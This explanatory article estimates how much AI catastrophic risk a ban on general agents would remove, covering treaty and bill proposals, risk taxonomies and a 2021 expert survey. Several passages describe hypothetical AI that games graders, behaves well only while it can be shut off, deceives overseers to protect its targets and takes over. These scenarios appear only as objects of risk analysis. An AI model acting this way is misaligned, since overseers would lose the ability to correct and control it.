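# AI catastrophic risk estimates sorted by source, and the share a narrow-only regime would cover

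## What would a narrow-only regime forbid, and which catastrophes are being counted?

Estimates of AI catastrophic risk give the probability that artificial intelligence will kill a large part of humanity or permanently take away people's power over their own future. Researchers, forecasters and the heads of AI companies publish them, usually as one number per person. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) collects several. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, has put a "twenty percent probability" on AI turning out catastrophic. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something going badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25%.

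An overall estimate of AI catastrophic risk combines dangers that have little in common. A terrorist who designs a virus with an AI model's help, a missile-warning system that misreads a radar echo, and a group of AI agents that stops following instructions could each cause mass death, but a law that prevents one may do nothing about the other two.

A narrow-only regime is a rule that allows AI systems built for bounded tasks and forbids general agents. A general agent is an AI system that can pursue goals over many steps, with little supervision, across most kinds of work. No country has adopted such a rule, but three proposals come near it, and they differ in what a ban would remove.

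### Three proposals

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. Their draft treaty of November 2025 aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to build it safely. They expect this could take decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the treaty, mainly by limiting the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. The 10^24 limit is low even by 2025 standards. Training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so the treaty would have ruled out both.

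A cap on training compute becomes less effective over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed falls to a third each year. On that trend, a training run at the cap would after two years produce a model as capable as one that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start. The draft therefore also bans research that makes general models more capable, a step its drafters admit is controversial, but explicitly exempts application-specific work such as self-driving cars.

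The draft treaty would let anyone who has a general model when it comes into force keep running it, because policing how people run models would take more invasive controls than policing how they train them. The drafters acknowledge that this only works if the halt comes early. Once somebody has trained a system that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to control its use as well.

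The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, draws the line by a system's properties rather than by how much computing went into it. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes artificial general intelligence as the overlap of autonomy (it acts independently), generality (it works across many fields and adapts to new ones) and intelligence (it is good at cognitive tasks). Aguirre sees the danger in combining all three at a high level. A system with only one or two is what Aguirre calls "Tool AI", and it would stay legal, however capable, as long as people can control it to a degree that matches its power. Aguirre proposes caps on the computing used to train and run models, and strict liability for systems that combine the three properties, so that their developers would pay for harm even when they had not been careless. Developers of more limited systems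 would get a safe harbour from that liability. Aguirre accepts that Tool AI carries risks, but claims they are ones "we can govern, like those of other powerful technologies". That claim does not specify how large the remaining risks are.

The third proposal is a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026 and which has not become law. The bill's central ban covers two kinds of system. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that one is a system that outperforms people at most kinds of cognitive work, and the other is a system that could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. The sponsors' own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes the first kind more broadly, as systems that "match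 or exceed" people across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. An AI worker only as good as a competent person at most things fits the sponsors' description but probably not Stan's.

Along with the ban, the sponsors propose an immediate pause in work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, ten times the treaty's cap. Work would resume only when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

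The bill's broadest provision is its list of six "precursor" traits. Any one of them would make a system illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article hostile to the bill. The list includes the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and for a system to modify its own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs. But the sponsors' press release described today's models as able to hack into computers and automate AI research, and Reason naturally concludes that the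 bill would outlaw systems the leading companies already have.

That reading seems right, judging by the quoted words. None of the listed traits concerns generality, so a model that only designs molecules would fail the weapons test if it designed nerve agents well, even though it is very narrow. The bill is therefore stricter on dangerous narrow systems than a narrow-only regime would be. The treaty, however, is more lenient than such a regime towards general agents that already exist. Aguirre's test is the closest to a narrow-only regime, though it too would allow an autonomous, general system that was not especially intelligent.

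### Why "narrow", "general" and "agentic" are separate properties

People often use "narrow" to mean weak or passive, and "general" to mean autonomous. Three familiar kinds of system show why this goes wrong.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, is narrow, extremely capable and not agentic at all. It predicts a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence, far better than any human can, and does nothing else. It takes no actions, and a biologist reads the prediction and decides what to do.

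Coding agents are a different case because they have a good deal of autonomy within one line of work. Given a bug report, a coding agent reads the files, edits them, runs the tests and tries something else if they fail, perhaps for hours with nobody watching. But coding agents run on general language models, and they stay within software mostly because of the tools and instructions their makers supply. With a browser, an email account and a budget, the same model would be close to a general agent. A regulator would have to decide whether "narrow" describes the product or the model underneath. Aguirre defines narrow AI as a system deliberately trained for a particular task or small set of tasks, which needs retraining for anything new. By that definition, a coding agent that runs on a general model is not narrow.

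A narrow-only regime prohibits general agents, so it would still allow a general chatbot that takes no actions. Such a chatbot can explain a tax rule, draft a eulogy and check a proof, but it leaves any action to a person. The regime would therefore not prevent harm that people do with the chatbot's advice. It would forbid wrapping the chatbot in a program that feeds its answers into tools and returns the results to it, because that would turn it into an agent.

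Chatbots make it hard to draw a clear line between what a narrow-only regime would forbid and what it would allow. A stricter rule could ban all general models, including chatbots, and would remove more risk. The treaty tends toward that stricter rule for future models, because a FLOP cap applies equally to chatbots and agents.

### Four sources of catastrophe

The risk a narrow-only regime would remove depends on where the catastrophes come from. Four sources cover most of the catastrophes people have in mind when they estimate the risk.

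**Misalignment** is the case in which a general agent pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. For example, a company might hand most of its research to AI agents that were trained to produce results that look good to a grader, and so learned aims that are not quite what anybody wanted. The agents behave well while people can still switch them off, then stop cooperating once they run the data centres and security systems. Scher and colleagues describe two ways this could lead to extinction. The AIs might kill humans deliberately, for instance to stop them from building rival AIs, or humans might die as a side effect of the AIs' projects.

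**Misuse** is people deliberately using AI to cause mass harm or seize power. For example, a small sect that wants to end civilisation might get step-by-step help from a model in making a virus more contagious, then release it in several airports. The AI does what its users ask. A general who uses AI surveillance and loyal automated police to make a coup permanent is also misusing AI.

An **accident** happens when an AI system fails or someone relies on it for a job it cannot do. It requires neither hostile people nor an AI with aims of its own. For example, an AI early-warning system classifies an unusual radar return as incoming missiles, an officer with six minutes to decide believes it, and a nuclear exchange follows. A similar error occurred without AI in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that did not exist. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov,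 judged the report a false alarm.

**Structural risk** is harm from how AI changes competition, power or institutions, with no single culprit or failure. For example, firms hand decisions to AI because their rivals have done so, and governments follow. Tax revenue comes to depend more on machines than on workers, and officials lose their reasons to care what citizens want. Each step is sensible for whoever takes it, but after thirty years people have no leverage left, having lost it too gradually for anyone to say when.

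The main published taxonomies cover roughly the same risks but group them differently. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts them by cause: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks (sloppy safety practice, leaks, accidents) and rogue AIs. The International AI Safety Report, a review written for governments by a large expert panel that Bengio chairs, has three groups: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. MIT's AI Risk Repository, a database of risks drawn from many earlier frameworks, has seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human–computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; and AI system safety, failures and limitations.

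| Source | Hendrycks and colleagues | International AI Safety Report | MIT repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Rogue AIs | Malfunctions (loss of control) | System safety and failures (AI pursuing its own goals) |
| Misuse | Malicious use | Malicious use | Malicious actors and misuse |
| Accident | Organisational risks | Malfunctions (unreliable systems) | System safety and failures (lack of capability or robustness); over-reliance, under human–computer interaction |
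| Structural risk | AI race | Systemic risks | Socioeconomic and environmental harms; loss of human agency, under human–computer interaction |

Misuse is easy to match across the schemes, but misalignment and accident are not, because the International AI Safety Report and the MIT repository each put them in a single category. That grouping is reasonable for many purposes, since in both cases a machine does something its makers did not want. But a ban on general agents would affect the risk from an agent with the wrong aims quite differently from the risk from a faulty radar classifier, so a probability for "malfunctions" as a whole must be split before it can be used here. The count excludes the MIT domains on discrimination, privacy and misinformation, because most of the harms in them are serious but well short of catastrophe.

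Some scenarios have more than one cause. A race between companies may lead one of them to deploy a misaligned agent too early, and a forecaster could count the resulting takeover as either misalignment or structural risk. Sorting by what does the damage puts it under misalignment, because the agent's own aims are what people could not survive, and reserves structural risk for cases without such an agent. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss another overlap, in which somebody releases a power-seeking AI on purpose. This counts as misuse even if AI ends up in control, because the person who set the AI's aims intended them. Loss of control, or AI takeover, is therefore an outcome in which AI systems, rather than people, come to decide what happens and people cannot reverse it. In the literature, misalignment is the usual cause of that outcome, but not the only one.

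### How bad counts as a catastrophe

Published estimates also differ in how severe an outcome must be to count. The strictest threshold is human extinction. Existential catastrophe is broader, covering both extinction and a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. It would include a world in which eight billion people live comfortably under AI rulers they can never remove, or a dictatorship that AI made impossible to overthrow. A lower threshold is a large but recoverable disaster, which forecasters often define by the number of deaths. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise, set the threshold at the death of a tenth of humanity within five years.

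These thresholds overlap but do not nest neatly. Every extinction is an existential catastrophe, and it also passes the ten-per-cent mark if the deaths come quickly enough. A bloodless, permanent takeover is also an existential catastrophe, but it never reaches that mark. Much of the public record is vaguer. Amodei's "scale of human civilization" could mean any of the three. AI researchers in a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues answered a question about outcomes that are "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" and had to decide for themselves what else counted. According to Roll Call, Sanders has publicly worried about an event on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, which is a different order of harm.

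The choice of threshold changes which source looks biggest. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive the wars, attacks and economic shocks that come from AI as an increasingly capable tool, and that the irreversible danger comes from AI that stops being a tool. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone who agrees with them puts 4% on a misuse disaster that kills a tenth of humanity and 4% on a misalignment disaster that kills as many, but thinks the first would lead to extinction one time in forty and the second three times in four. Counting only these two sources, misalignment makes up half of the disaster risk but about 97% of the extinction risk (3 points out of 3.1). The share would rise much less for someone who thinks engineered pandemics could cause extinction.

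The covered share is the fraction of the AI catastrophe risk estimated by a given expert, forecaster or survey respondent that would disappear if everyone obeyed a narrow-only regime. Estimating it requires a stated threshold, a division of the risk by source, and a judgement, for each source, of how much would still happen in a world with AlphaFold and chatbots but no general agents. Multiplying each source's share of the risk by the fraction that depends on general agents, and adding up the results, gives the covered share.

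## How is a probability of catastrophe turned into a covered share?

The covered share is the fraction of the probability of an AI catastrophe that would be removed if the world had no general agents but was otherwise the same. It is the probability on the current course, which includes general agents, minus the probability without them, divided by the probability on the current course. If someone puts the chance at 10% on the current course and 4% without general agents, the covered share is 60%.

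Epidemiologists call the same measure the population attributable fraction. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost*, a Canadian study of smoking, defines it as the proportional fall in disease or death that would follow if people's exposure to a risk factor fell to a lower level and nothing else changed. Here, the risk factor is general agents instead of tobacco. *Disease proportions attributable to environment* points out that an attributable proportion doesn't show whether anyone can remove the cause in practice. Likewise, a covered share of 60% doesn't show whether governments could enforce the rule.

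### Source shares and dependence

People who publish an estimate usually give only the first of the two probabilities, so anyone who wants the second has to build it from parts. That takes two numbers for each source: its share of the person's total (the source share) and the fraction of its risk that would not occur without general agents (its dependence). If a source contributes 4 points to the total and has a dependence of 0.5, the regime removes 2 of those points. As a formula:

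covered share = sum over the four sources of (source share × dependence)

Suppose a hypothetical person puts the total risk at 10%, made up of 5 percentage points for misalignment, 2.5 for misuse, 1 for accidents and 1.5 for structural risk. Misalignment gets a dependence of 1 because, by definition, a general agent causes it. The other three dependence values are debatable, so the table works through a low set and a high set. The evidence for both sets comes later, in the discussion of how much misuse, accident and structural risk needs a general agent.

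| Source | Points of risk | Source share | Low dependence | Points removed | High dependence | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 5 | 50% | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Misuse | 2.5 | 25% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.75 |
| Accident | 1 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Structural risk | 1.5 | 15% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Total | 10 | 100% | | 5.9 | | 8.35 |

The covered share is 59% with the low values and about 84% with the high ones. This person's view of where the risk comes from is the same in both cases, so the whole difference is due to the dependence of the three smaller sources. Misuse alone accounts for about half of it.

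Dependence has to allow for substitution. A sect that would have planned an attack with a general agent might manage it more slowly with a chatbot and a narrow protein-design model, in which case the regime has not prevented the catastrophe. A dependence of 0.2 for misuse means that four in five misuse catastrophes would still happen under the regime. Dependence could in principle be negative, if general agents did more to stop engineered pandemics than to help people start them.

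### Why the loss-of-control share is a floor

Some estimates separate the risk of losing control of AI from everything else, but that risk is only part of the covered share, because a ban on general agents would also prevent catastrophes in which the agents do exactly as they are told. For example, a president planning a coup normally needs thousands of officials and officers to go along with it, and some of them will refuse. Obedient general agents could do their work instead. Nobody loses control of any AI in this case, but the coup would fail without the agents. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) likewise note that misuse in general can begin with a system working as intended.

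*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, written in 2023 for an essay contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates the risk of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming AGI arrives by 2070. It defines AGI as AI that can do every economically valuable cognitive task as well as a human professional. The essay tries to cover every kind of catastrophe that AGI could cause, and separates those where people lose control of the AGI from those where they keep it. Using forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus, it puts the chance of an AGI-related global catastrophe at 26%. It then applies its own judgements about how many of those catastrophes would be unrecoverable, and puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 11.7%, of which 5.7 percentage points come from loss of control and 6.0 from AGI that people still control.

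On these figures the loss-of-control share is 49%. The covered share would be the same only if none of the second group's risk depended on AGI. It is probably higher, because that group includes permanent rule by a few people with AGI at their disposal. If half of the second group's risk depended on AGI, the covered share would be 74%. It probably would not reach 100%, because the second group also includes engineered pandemics, and the essay suggests that AlphaFold, a narrow system, might already make those more likely. According to the essay, AGI could also help defend against a pandemic but would probably help attackers more. If so, keeping AI narrow would at least not increase the risk from misuse.

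The 49% is a rough floor. The contest essay relies on point estimates, many of which are its writers' guesses. Its loss-of-control figure includes wars that escalate by mistake because armies have automated their decisions, though a narrow system could also cause this. The figure also includes mixed cases, such as a misaligned AGI that degrades public debate until a nuclear war breaks out. Both choices make it larger. The floor also depends on the threshold. If recoverable catastrophes are included, loss of control accounts for 9.1 points out of 26, or 35%.

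A figure for one source can also be mistaken for a total. In a note added in 2022, Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI alone at over 10% by 2070. Dividing that figure among four sources would be a mistake, because all of it belongs to misalignment and any risk from the other three would be additional.

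### Primary causes and necessary causes

The covered share depends on whether each catastrophe would have happened without general agents. People dividing up the risk tend to sort catastrophes by their main cause instead. In the coup, the president is the main cause, but the agents are also necessary. Classifying the coup as misuse is not wrong, but it doesn't establish whether a narrow-only regime would have prevented it.

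Surveys mostly ask what would cause a catastrophe. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked researchers to divide probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. One of the people who ran it later explained that they wanted to know what respondents thought had gone wrong, if something did, and had deliberately left out interventions. Such answers can supply source shares, but the dependence values must come from elsewhere.

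Health statistics have the same difficulty. *On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research* (Wang, 2026) discusses the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates what people around the world die and suffer from. The study assigns each death to exactly one cause. If a hundred people die with both HIV and tuberculosis, all hundred count as HIV deaths. This rule keeps the total equal to the number of people who died, but it also hides that better tuberculosis drugs might have saved some of the hundred.

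Removing a cause also doesn't reduce the total by exactly that cause's share. Malaria accounts for 1.9% of the world's disease burden, measured in healthy years lost to illness and early death. Wang imagines eliminating the parasite all at once. The burden would not fall by exactly 1.9%, because some of the people spared would have a road accident or develop diabetes instead.

Counting necessary causes also has a drawback, because the fractions no longer add up to 100%. A heart attack may require smoking, a bad diet and a lack of exercise together, and a study that counts it under all three will get a total above 100%. *The methodology of quantitative risk assessment studies* warns that researchers generally cannot sum such fractions for this reason. Similarly, if a race between AI companies pushes one of them to release a misaligned agent that takes over, either ending the race or banning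 the agent would have prevented the catastrophe, so each measure gets full credit for it.

*Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* avoids this problem by dividing disease among whole combinations of causes, with weights that sum to 100%. A narrow-only regime is an easier case than most because it removes only one cause, the agent. Estimating its effect doesn't require dividing the blame between the race and the agent, as long as we know that the catastrophe could not have happened without the agent.

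### When a second catastrophe is waiting

Causes also overlap when either alone would have been enough. For example, someone might give misalignment a 50% chance of ending civilisation and everything else a 20% chance, and treat the two as independent. Civilisation survives only if it escapes both dangers, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, so the total risk is 60%, not the 70% that adding the two would give. If the regime removes the risk from misalignment, and we assume for simplicity that the other dangers do not need general agents, a 20% risk remains. The regime has then removed 40 of the 60 percentage points, a covered share of 67%.

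Sorting the same 60 points by primary cause gives a different share. In 40 of them only misalignment would have struck, and in 10 only something else. In the last 10 both dangers are present, and the primary cause is whichever strikes first. Splitting those 10 evenly gives misalignment 45 of the 60 points, or 75%. Counting them all as misalignment, as the contest essay does with its mixed cases, raises the share to 83%. But the regime would not save people in the worlds where both dangers are present, because those who escaped the misaligned agents would still die in the war or the pandemic.

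As an exception to the floor argument, a misalignment share based on primary causes can be higher than the covered share if a second catastrophe would have happened even without the first. In the formula, the correction belongs in the dependence of misalignment, which falls from 1 to 0.89 in this example (40 points out of 45).

The correction matters mainly for people with high risk estimates. If the two risks are 5% and 2%, the total is 6.9%, and eliminating the first removes 71% of it, compared with 72% if the overlap is split evenly. For anyone whose total is around 10% or lower, the uncertainty about how the two risks depend on each other is far larger than this difference.

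The calculation also assumes that the risks are independent, which is doubtful because a reckless arms race would raise several of them together. In the first example, if the other dangers threatened only worlds that misalignment would have destroyed anyway, the total risk would be 50% and the regime would remove 60% of it. If they never threatened the same worlds as misalignment, the total would be 70% and the regime would remove 71% of it.

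There is some evidence that people handle combined risks badly. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) repeatedly gave 783 people in the United States an imaginary $100 million to divide among three independent threats to humanity. Humanity has to survive all three, so the survival chances multiply. Other things being equal, money therefore helps most against the threat humanity is least likely to survive. With survival chances of 4% and 40%, for example, raising the first to 9% is better than raising the second to 80%, because overall survival is then 3.6% rather than 3.2%. The participants spread their money too evenly and gave too little to the threats humanity was least likely to survive. This evidence is indirect, because they were allocating money rather than dividing a risk among its causes. Still, it is a reason to doubt that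 someone who quickly splits a 60% risk into shares has accounted for the overlap correctly. Asking them directly how much risk would remain in a world without general agents would avoid the problem.

### Averaging over people who disagree

The share also depends on how a survey combines people's answers. Suppose one person puts the total risk at 40% and attributes 90% of it to misalignment, while another puts it at 0.4% and attributes 10%. The average of their misalignment shares is 50%. But adding their risks before calculating the share gives 36 + 0.04 = 36.04 percentage points of misalignment risk out of 40.4, or 89%.

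*Disease proportions attributable to environment* describes a medical version of this, in which a small attributable proportion can represent more illness where a disease is common than a large proportion does where it is rare. Both averages are valid. The 50% is the average of what the respondents believe about the source of the risk, counting each equally, while the 89% is a share of their average probability of catastrophe, 20.2%. A minister who thought both respondents equally likely to be right, and wanted to know how much risk a ban would remove, should use pooled risk.

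Pooling nearly reproduces the pessimist's opinion. A hundred people like the second person would be needed to bring the pooled share down to 50%, and by then the average share would be 11%. A survey's pooled figure may therefore reflect the views of its few most worried respondents.

Disagreement on this scale is common. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which turns Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model of the risk from misaligned AI, notes that two experts may put the same probability at 15% and 80%, while weather forecasters rarely differ that much. The answers from Carlsmith's reviewers imply a median risk of 9.15%, and in the distribution fitted to those answers, about one expert in ten is above 17%. The paper keeps the whole spread in the model, on the grounds that a single probability made by combining such answers is probably not credible enough to base a decision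 on.

The same treatment suits the covered share. With a dependence of 0.2 for everything except misalignment, the covered share is 92% for the pessimist above and 28% for the optimist. Those two numbers are more useful to a reader than their average of 60% or the pooled figure of 91%, though a decision-maker may still need the pooled figure.

### Medians that do not add up

Surveys often publish a median for each answer because a few extreme replies have little effect on it. But the medians may not add up to 100%, even when each respondent's shares do. Three invented respondents show this, with covered shares calculated from the low dependence values used earlier.

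| | Misalignment | Misuse | Accident | Structural risk | Sum | Covered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 90% | 5% | 0% | 5% | 100% | 92% |
| Respondent B | 10% | 80% | 5% | 5% | 100% | 27.5% |
| Respondent C | 10% | 10% | 5% | 75% | 100% | 27.5% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 30% | 27.5% |
| Mean | 36.7% | 31.7% | 3.3% | 28.3% | 100% | 49% |

Each of the three respondents assigns a large share to a different source of risk, so the medians leave out all three large shares. Putting the four median shares into the formula gives a covered share of 13.5%, which is lower than any respondent's own figure. Scaling the medians up to total 100% gives 45%, but it also raises the accident share to 17%, when no respondent put it above 5%.

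The gap also appears in real surveys of experts. Hoffmann, Devleesschauwer and colleagues (2017), in *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, report how 73 specialists recruited for the World Health Organization divided illness among foods. For Campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning, the median shares for one group of European countries add up to only 89%. The mean shares for one group of countries in the Americas add up to 100%, apart from rounding. The researchers drew 10,000 random sets of shares from the experts' combined answers and divided each set by its own sum, which guarantees that the means will total 100% but not that the medians will. Sapp, Amaya and colleagues (2022), in *Attribution of country level foodborne disease to food group and food types*, used the same method in three African countries and told their experts in advance that their medians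 should total close to 100%, but not necessarily exactly.

The solution for AI risk surveys is to calculate each respondent's covered share first and then take the median, which gives 27.5% for the three people above. This requires individual answers, so if a survey publishes only medians, a covered share calculated from them is an approximation. It is least accurate when respondents disagree about which danger is the main one.

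## What do people answer when asked to divide the risk among causes?

Hardly anyone has asked experts to divide the risk of an AI catastrophe among its causes. The fullest attempt is *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, published in 2021. In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers at the main organisations working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, then estimate how likely each of five scenarios, or some other scenario, was to have occurred. Their answers are therefore shares of the risk rather than absolute risks, and such shares are needed to estimate how much of the risk a narrow-only regime would cover.

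All of these people had made AI risk their career, so their answers are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general think. Even so, their estimates of the total risk ranged from 0.1% to 100%, with a median of about 10%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the unpublished full paper.

### The five scenarios

The organisers called their first scenario "Superintelligence", after Nick Bostrom's 2014 book. In this scenario, a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of taking over the world, and the future then contains very little of what people value. The book also describes many other scenarios, and the organisers later thought the label was a mistake.

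Two more scenarios come from "What failure looks like", a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In the essay's second part, developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence. According to Astral Codex Ten, these systems behave well as long as good behaviour keeps them running and in charge of important things. Then something unusual weakens people's ability to control them, and many turn against people at once. Humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.

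The first part of Christiano's essay describes a slower scenario without a revolt. AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as profits, votes or reported crimes, instead of the things people wanted those numbers to track. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a robot policeman, told to reduce the crime rate, that makes crimes harder to report and then deceives anyone who might close the loophole. As systems like this take over more of society, the figures look fine while people permanently lose some of their influence.

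In the other two scenarios, people do the damage. "War" means a war between humans that causes an existential catastrophe which would not have happened without developments in AI. For example, one country might attack while it has a lead in military AI, or AI might undermine nuclear deterrence. "Misuse" means any other deliberate misuse of AI that causes an existential catastrophe, such as terrorists using an AI-designed pathogen or a dictatorship using AI to crush dissent permanently.

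### An even split that few respondents shared

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other". The means were between 15% and 18% for the five and 25% for "other". On these figures alone, the field seems to think all five are about equally likely.

Few respondents divided the risk evenly among the six options. Of the 75 respondents, 89% gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios, and 64% gave 10% or less to at least three. Every scenario also had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. The middle half of the answers for "Superintelligence" ran from 5% to 20%, and this range was about twice as wide for some other options. On average, answers were 9 to 18 percentage points from the mean, depending on the option. If respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option, that distance would have been about 28 points,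 so the actual distances were about a third to two-thirds of what complete polarisation would produce.

Astral Codex Ten found the even averages surprising, having expected higher ones for war and misuse than for "Superintelligence". People could do terrible things with fairly ordinary AI before anyone builds the kind of system Bostrom describes. That is a good reason to expect a disaster from war or misuse first, but a weaker reason to expect an existential catastrophe from them, and the respondents were dividing up only the cases from which humanity does not recover.

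The organisers also added up each person's answers for the three scenarios in which misaligned AI systems take control ("Superintelligence" and both parts of "What failure looks like"). The median total was 50%. Adding the three published medians instead gives between 30% and 37.5%, which understates the median total because the sum of medians need not equal the median of the sums.

### Sorting the scenarios into the four sources

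Three of the six options have an obvious place among the four sources. The others could go in more than one.

| Option | Mean answer | Most natural source | Other defensible source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | 15–18% | Misalignment | |
| "What failure looks like", part 2 (influence-seeking AIs) | 15–18% | Misalignment | |
| "What failure looks like", part 1 (easy-to-measure goals) | 15–18% | Misalignment | Structural risk |
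| War | 15–18% | Structural risk | Misuse |
| Misuse | 15–18% | Misuse | |
| Other | 25% | Unknown | Any of the four |

The slow story in the first part of Christiano's essay is the hardest to classify. Its AI systems pursue aims that nobody really wanted, which is misalignment by definition. But their developers chose those aims as stand-ins for something better, and no particular system is to blame for the outcome. A company that maximises a misleading number without any AI makes the same mistake. Misalignment still seems the better label if the systems deceive people to protect their targets, as the robot policeman does. If they only pursue the targets they were given, and institutions gradually drift with them, the risk is structural. The distinction matters because some of that drift could come from narrow systems, such as one that ranks posts or sets prices, which a narrow-only regime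 would leave in place.

War is disputable in a different way, because the survey's definition allows both misuse and structural causes. A government that uses AI weapons to wipe out its enemies is misusing AI. But if AI makes each side fear that the other could destroy its missiles in a first strike, and one then attacks with ordinary nuclear weapons, the cause is structural.

Source shares must add up to 100%, but the published means total between 100% and 115%. Respondents could leave some scenarios blank, which may explain part of any excess. Scaling the means to 100% and treating the five scenarios as equal gives each scenario 15 or 16% and "other" 22 to 25%. The lowest reasonable share for misalignment is about 30%, counting only "Superintelligence" and the influence-seeking AIs. Adding the slow story raises it to about 46%, close to the median respondent's 50%. Also counting everything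 under "other" gives the highest share, about 70%. These figures move by at most four points if the five means differ within their published range.

In the same exercise, misuse accounts for between 15% and 55% of the risk, and structural risk for between 0% and 55%. The range for accidents is 0% to about 25%, because none of the five scenarios is an accident. Respondents would have had to put a missile-warning system that mistakes a radar echo for an attack under "other", unless they counted the retaliation as a deliberate human act and put it under war.

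These ranges show how much the averages depend on sorting, but individual respondents differ by more. Respondents who gave "Superintelligence" at least 70% have a misalignment share of at least 70%. For those who gave misuse at least 70%, that share is at most about 30%, even if all the remaining risk is counted as misalignment.

### How much weight the answers can bear

Respondents had little confidence in their own estimates, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6 (as certain as the probabilities of a fair die). The organisers had also asked people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so some of those who answered may have thought about a scenario for little longer than that.

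"Other" is a particular problem because it had the highest median of the six options. Some respondents described their scenarios in free text, and most of those had no public write-up at the time. A quarter of the average respondent's probability therefore went to dangers that nobody outside the survey could examine, and nobody can say how much of that risk would require a general agent.

The scenarios also overlapped, as several respondents pointed out. When the organisers tested the questionnaire, testers disagreed about whether the scenarios should be mutually exclusive. The organisers made a change that one tester suggested, and the next tester suggested changing it back. One organiser later wrote that the questions had needed more precise concepts than the field had, so people may have answered different questions without anyone noticing.

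The definition of an AI catastrophe was also unusually wide. It covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Read literally, this includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a safe and powerful AI would have prevented, had someone built it. When a reader raised this case after the results came out, the organisers replied that they had meant to include it, but agreed that respondents may not have understood the question that way. A narrow-only regime could do nothing about a catastrophe caused by too little AI, and might make one more likely. Most respondents probably never thought of such cases, but any probability that respondents did assign to them would lower the covered share.

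Astral Codex Ten reports that people in policy assigned somewhat more of the risk to war and misuse, while technical people assigned somewhat more to alignment failures. These differences, on the order of 10% versus 15%, were modest compared with the disagreement between individuals. The correlations between scenarios were also weak, so a person's answer on one does little to predict their answer on another.

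One commenter tried to derive priorities from the shares and calculated that research on hard alignment problems would be only twice as important as work on cooperation between countries and companies. An organiser advised against this because the scenarios do not correspond one to one with remedies. Better cooperation, for example, would probably make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely. The same caution applies to a narrow-only regime, which would also affect several scenarios.

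### Has anyone repeated the exercise?

The survey is now dated. Respondents completed it more than two years before ChatGPT, when no AI system could fix software unattended or help much with a pathogen. Their views were already changing, and 69% said they had lowered their probability for "Superintelligence" since they first worked in the field. Some may have lowered it because they came to expect another catastrophe to happen first, rather than because they found the scenario itself less plausible.

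Nobody appears to have repeated the exercise since. Researchers who ask for a total risk estimate usually don't ask about causes, or ask in a form that does not produce shares. For example, Rethink Priorities' *Survey on Intermediate Goals in AI Governance* (107 responses) asked how high people thought the risk of existential catastrophe from AI was and how they would feel about funding for 53 possible goals, but not where the risk came from.

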